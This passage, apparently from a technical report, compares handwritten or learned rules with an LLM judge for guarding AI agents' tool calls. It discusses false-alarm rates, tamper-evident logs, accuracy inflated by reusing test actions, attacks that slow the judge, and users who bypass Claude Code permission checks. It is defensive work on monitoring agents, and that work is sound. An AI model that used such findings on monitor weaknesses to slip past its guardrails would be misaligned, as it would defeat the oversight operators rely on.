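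### Conditions that favour structural rules

The case for a structural rule is strongest when it enforces a procedure that the organisation already requires. If company policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before reading account data, a call that skips this step is a violation whether or not anybody meant harm. This mostly removes the base-rate problem, because the rule doesn't depend on identifying which calls are attacks. It can still raise a false alarm if it is written incorrectly or the record of earlier calls is incomplete.

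Rules learned from past behaviour suit a narrow, stable workflow. The ticket agent has three tools and does much the same thing every day, so a new order of tool calls is informative and reviewers see few exceptions. Praetor's attack success rate was about four to six times as high for the travel planner and the research agent as for the structured roles.

More false alarms are acceptable when an action is irreversible, because an honest agent can retry a blocked email but nobody can recall one that has reached a stranger. Blocking is worthwhile as long as one missed attack does more harm than the false alarms raised for each attack caught. In the illustration, the rule raises about 17 false alarms per attack caught and the judge about 56.

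Limiting a check to irreversible actions can also raise the base rate of harmful calls. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls send, pay or delete something, and 80 of the 100 harmful calls are among them. With the same error rates, the rule would catch 48 harmful calls and raise about ten false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six would be real. A person could examine each one properly. Error rates might be worse in this group, because legitimate payments resemble fraudulent ones more than file searches do. But the false positive rate would have to rise almost fivefold before false alarms outnumbered real ones.

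When an argument has only a few valid values, a rule can check it against an exact list. The ticket office may permit only two recipients for a summary, the customer and the billing department. For longer lists, software can look up the current value in a trusted record, so nobody has to copy every change into the rule.

Some organisations also need to explain a decision later. A rule rerun on the recorded facts will give the same verdict. By contrast, Yang notes that the provider of DeepSeek-V3 doesn't guarantee identical answers even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Praetor logs the state, tool, arguments and time of each blocked call. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so later alterations are detectable. Aegis keeps a similar log with signatures that also covers the calls it allows.

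Such a log proves what the guardrail decided, but not that the decision was correct. Its explanations also vary in quality. "The recipient is not on the customer's account" identifies the problem for an auditor, whereas "No harmless trace contains this transition" means only that the action was new.

### Conditions that favour a judge

Structural rules lose most of these advantages in open-ended work. If an agent needs a new sequence of tools for every question, learned rules either allow a great deal or interrupt legitimate work.

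A judge is also more useful when permission depends on what the user meant, or when the harm is in the text, as in an email that promises the wrong refund. If a trusted record contains the correct amount, a rule could check the email against it, though something must first extract the figure from the email.

Learned rules may not be worth the effort for new or low-volume agents. Their operators have few traces to learn from, and the workflow may change before the rules are useful enough to justify the work of reviewing them. Operators can still use a few handwritten limits on irreversible actions, since these need no traces.

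A judge also handles unfamiliar traffic better than rules do, so AgentTrust treats its rules only as advice on such traffic. Relying on the judge leaves the system exposed to the judge's weaknesses, including attacks that make it too slow to use, so it makes sense to keep a few hard limits that the judge cannot lift.

### The case against relying on rules

Testing repeatedly on the same actions can make a set of rules look more complete than it is. When Yang ran successive versions of AgentTrust on the same 300 actions, accuracy rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 97.7% with 86, and adding another 84 rules left it at 97.0%. But accuracy was only 48.1% in the later rules-only test on unfamiliar actions.

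AgentTrust has detectors for dangerous sequences of actions, but its tests contained no sequences for them to find. Switching the detectors off therefore changed none of the accuracy figures, though it cut the time per action from 1.77 to 0.22 milliseconds. An operator could easily have mistaken the system's high overall score for evidence that its sequence rules worked.

Blocking work creates a different security problem, because people look for ways around a guardrail that gets in their way. If they switch off a strict rule, it protects them less than a looser one they would have left on. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers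 towards turning checks off entirely.

The exceptions people add can also outlast the reason for them. In June 2026, the share of Claude Code's command-line users with a rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.
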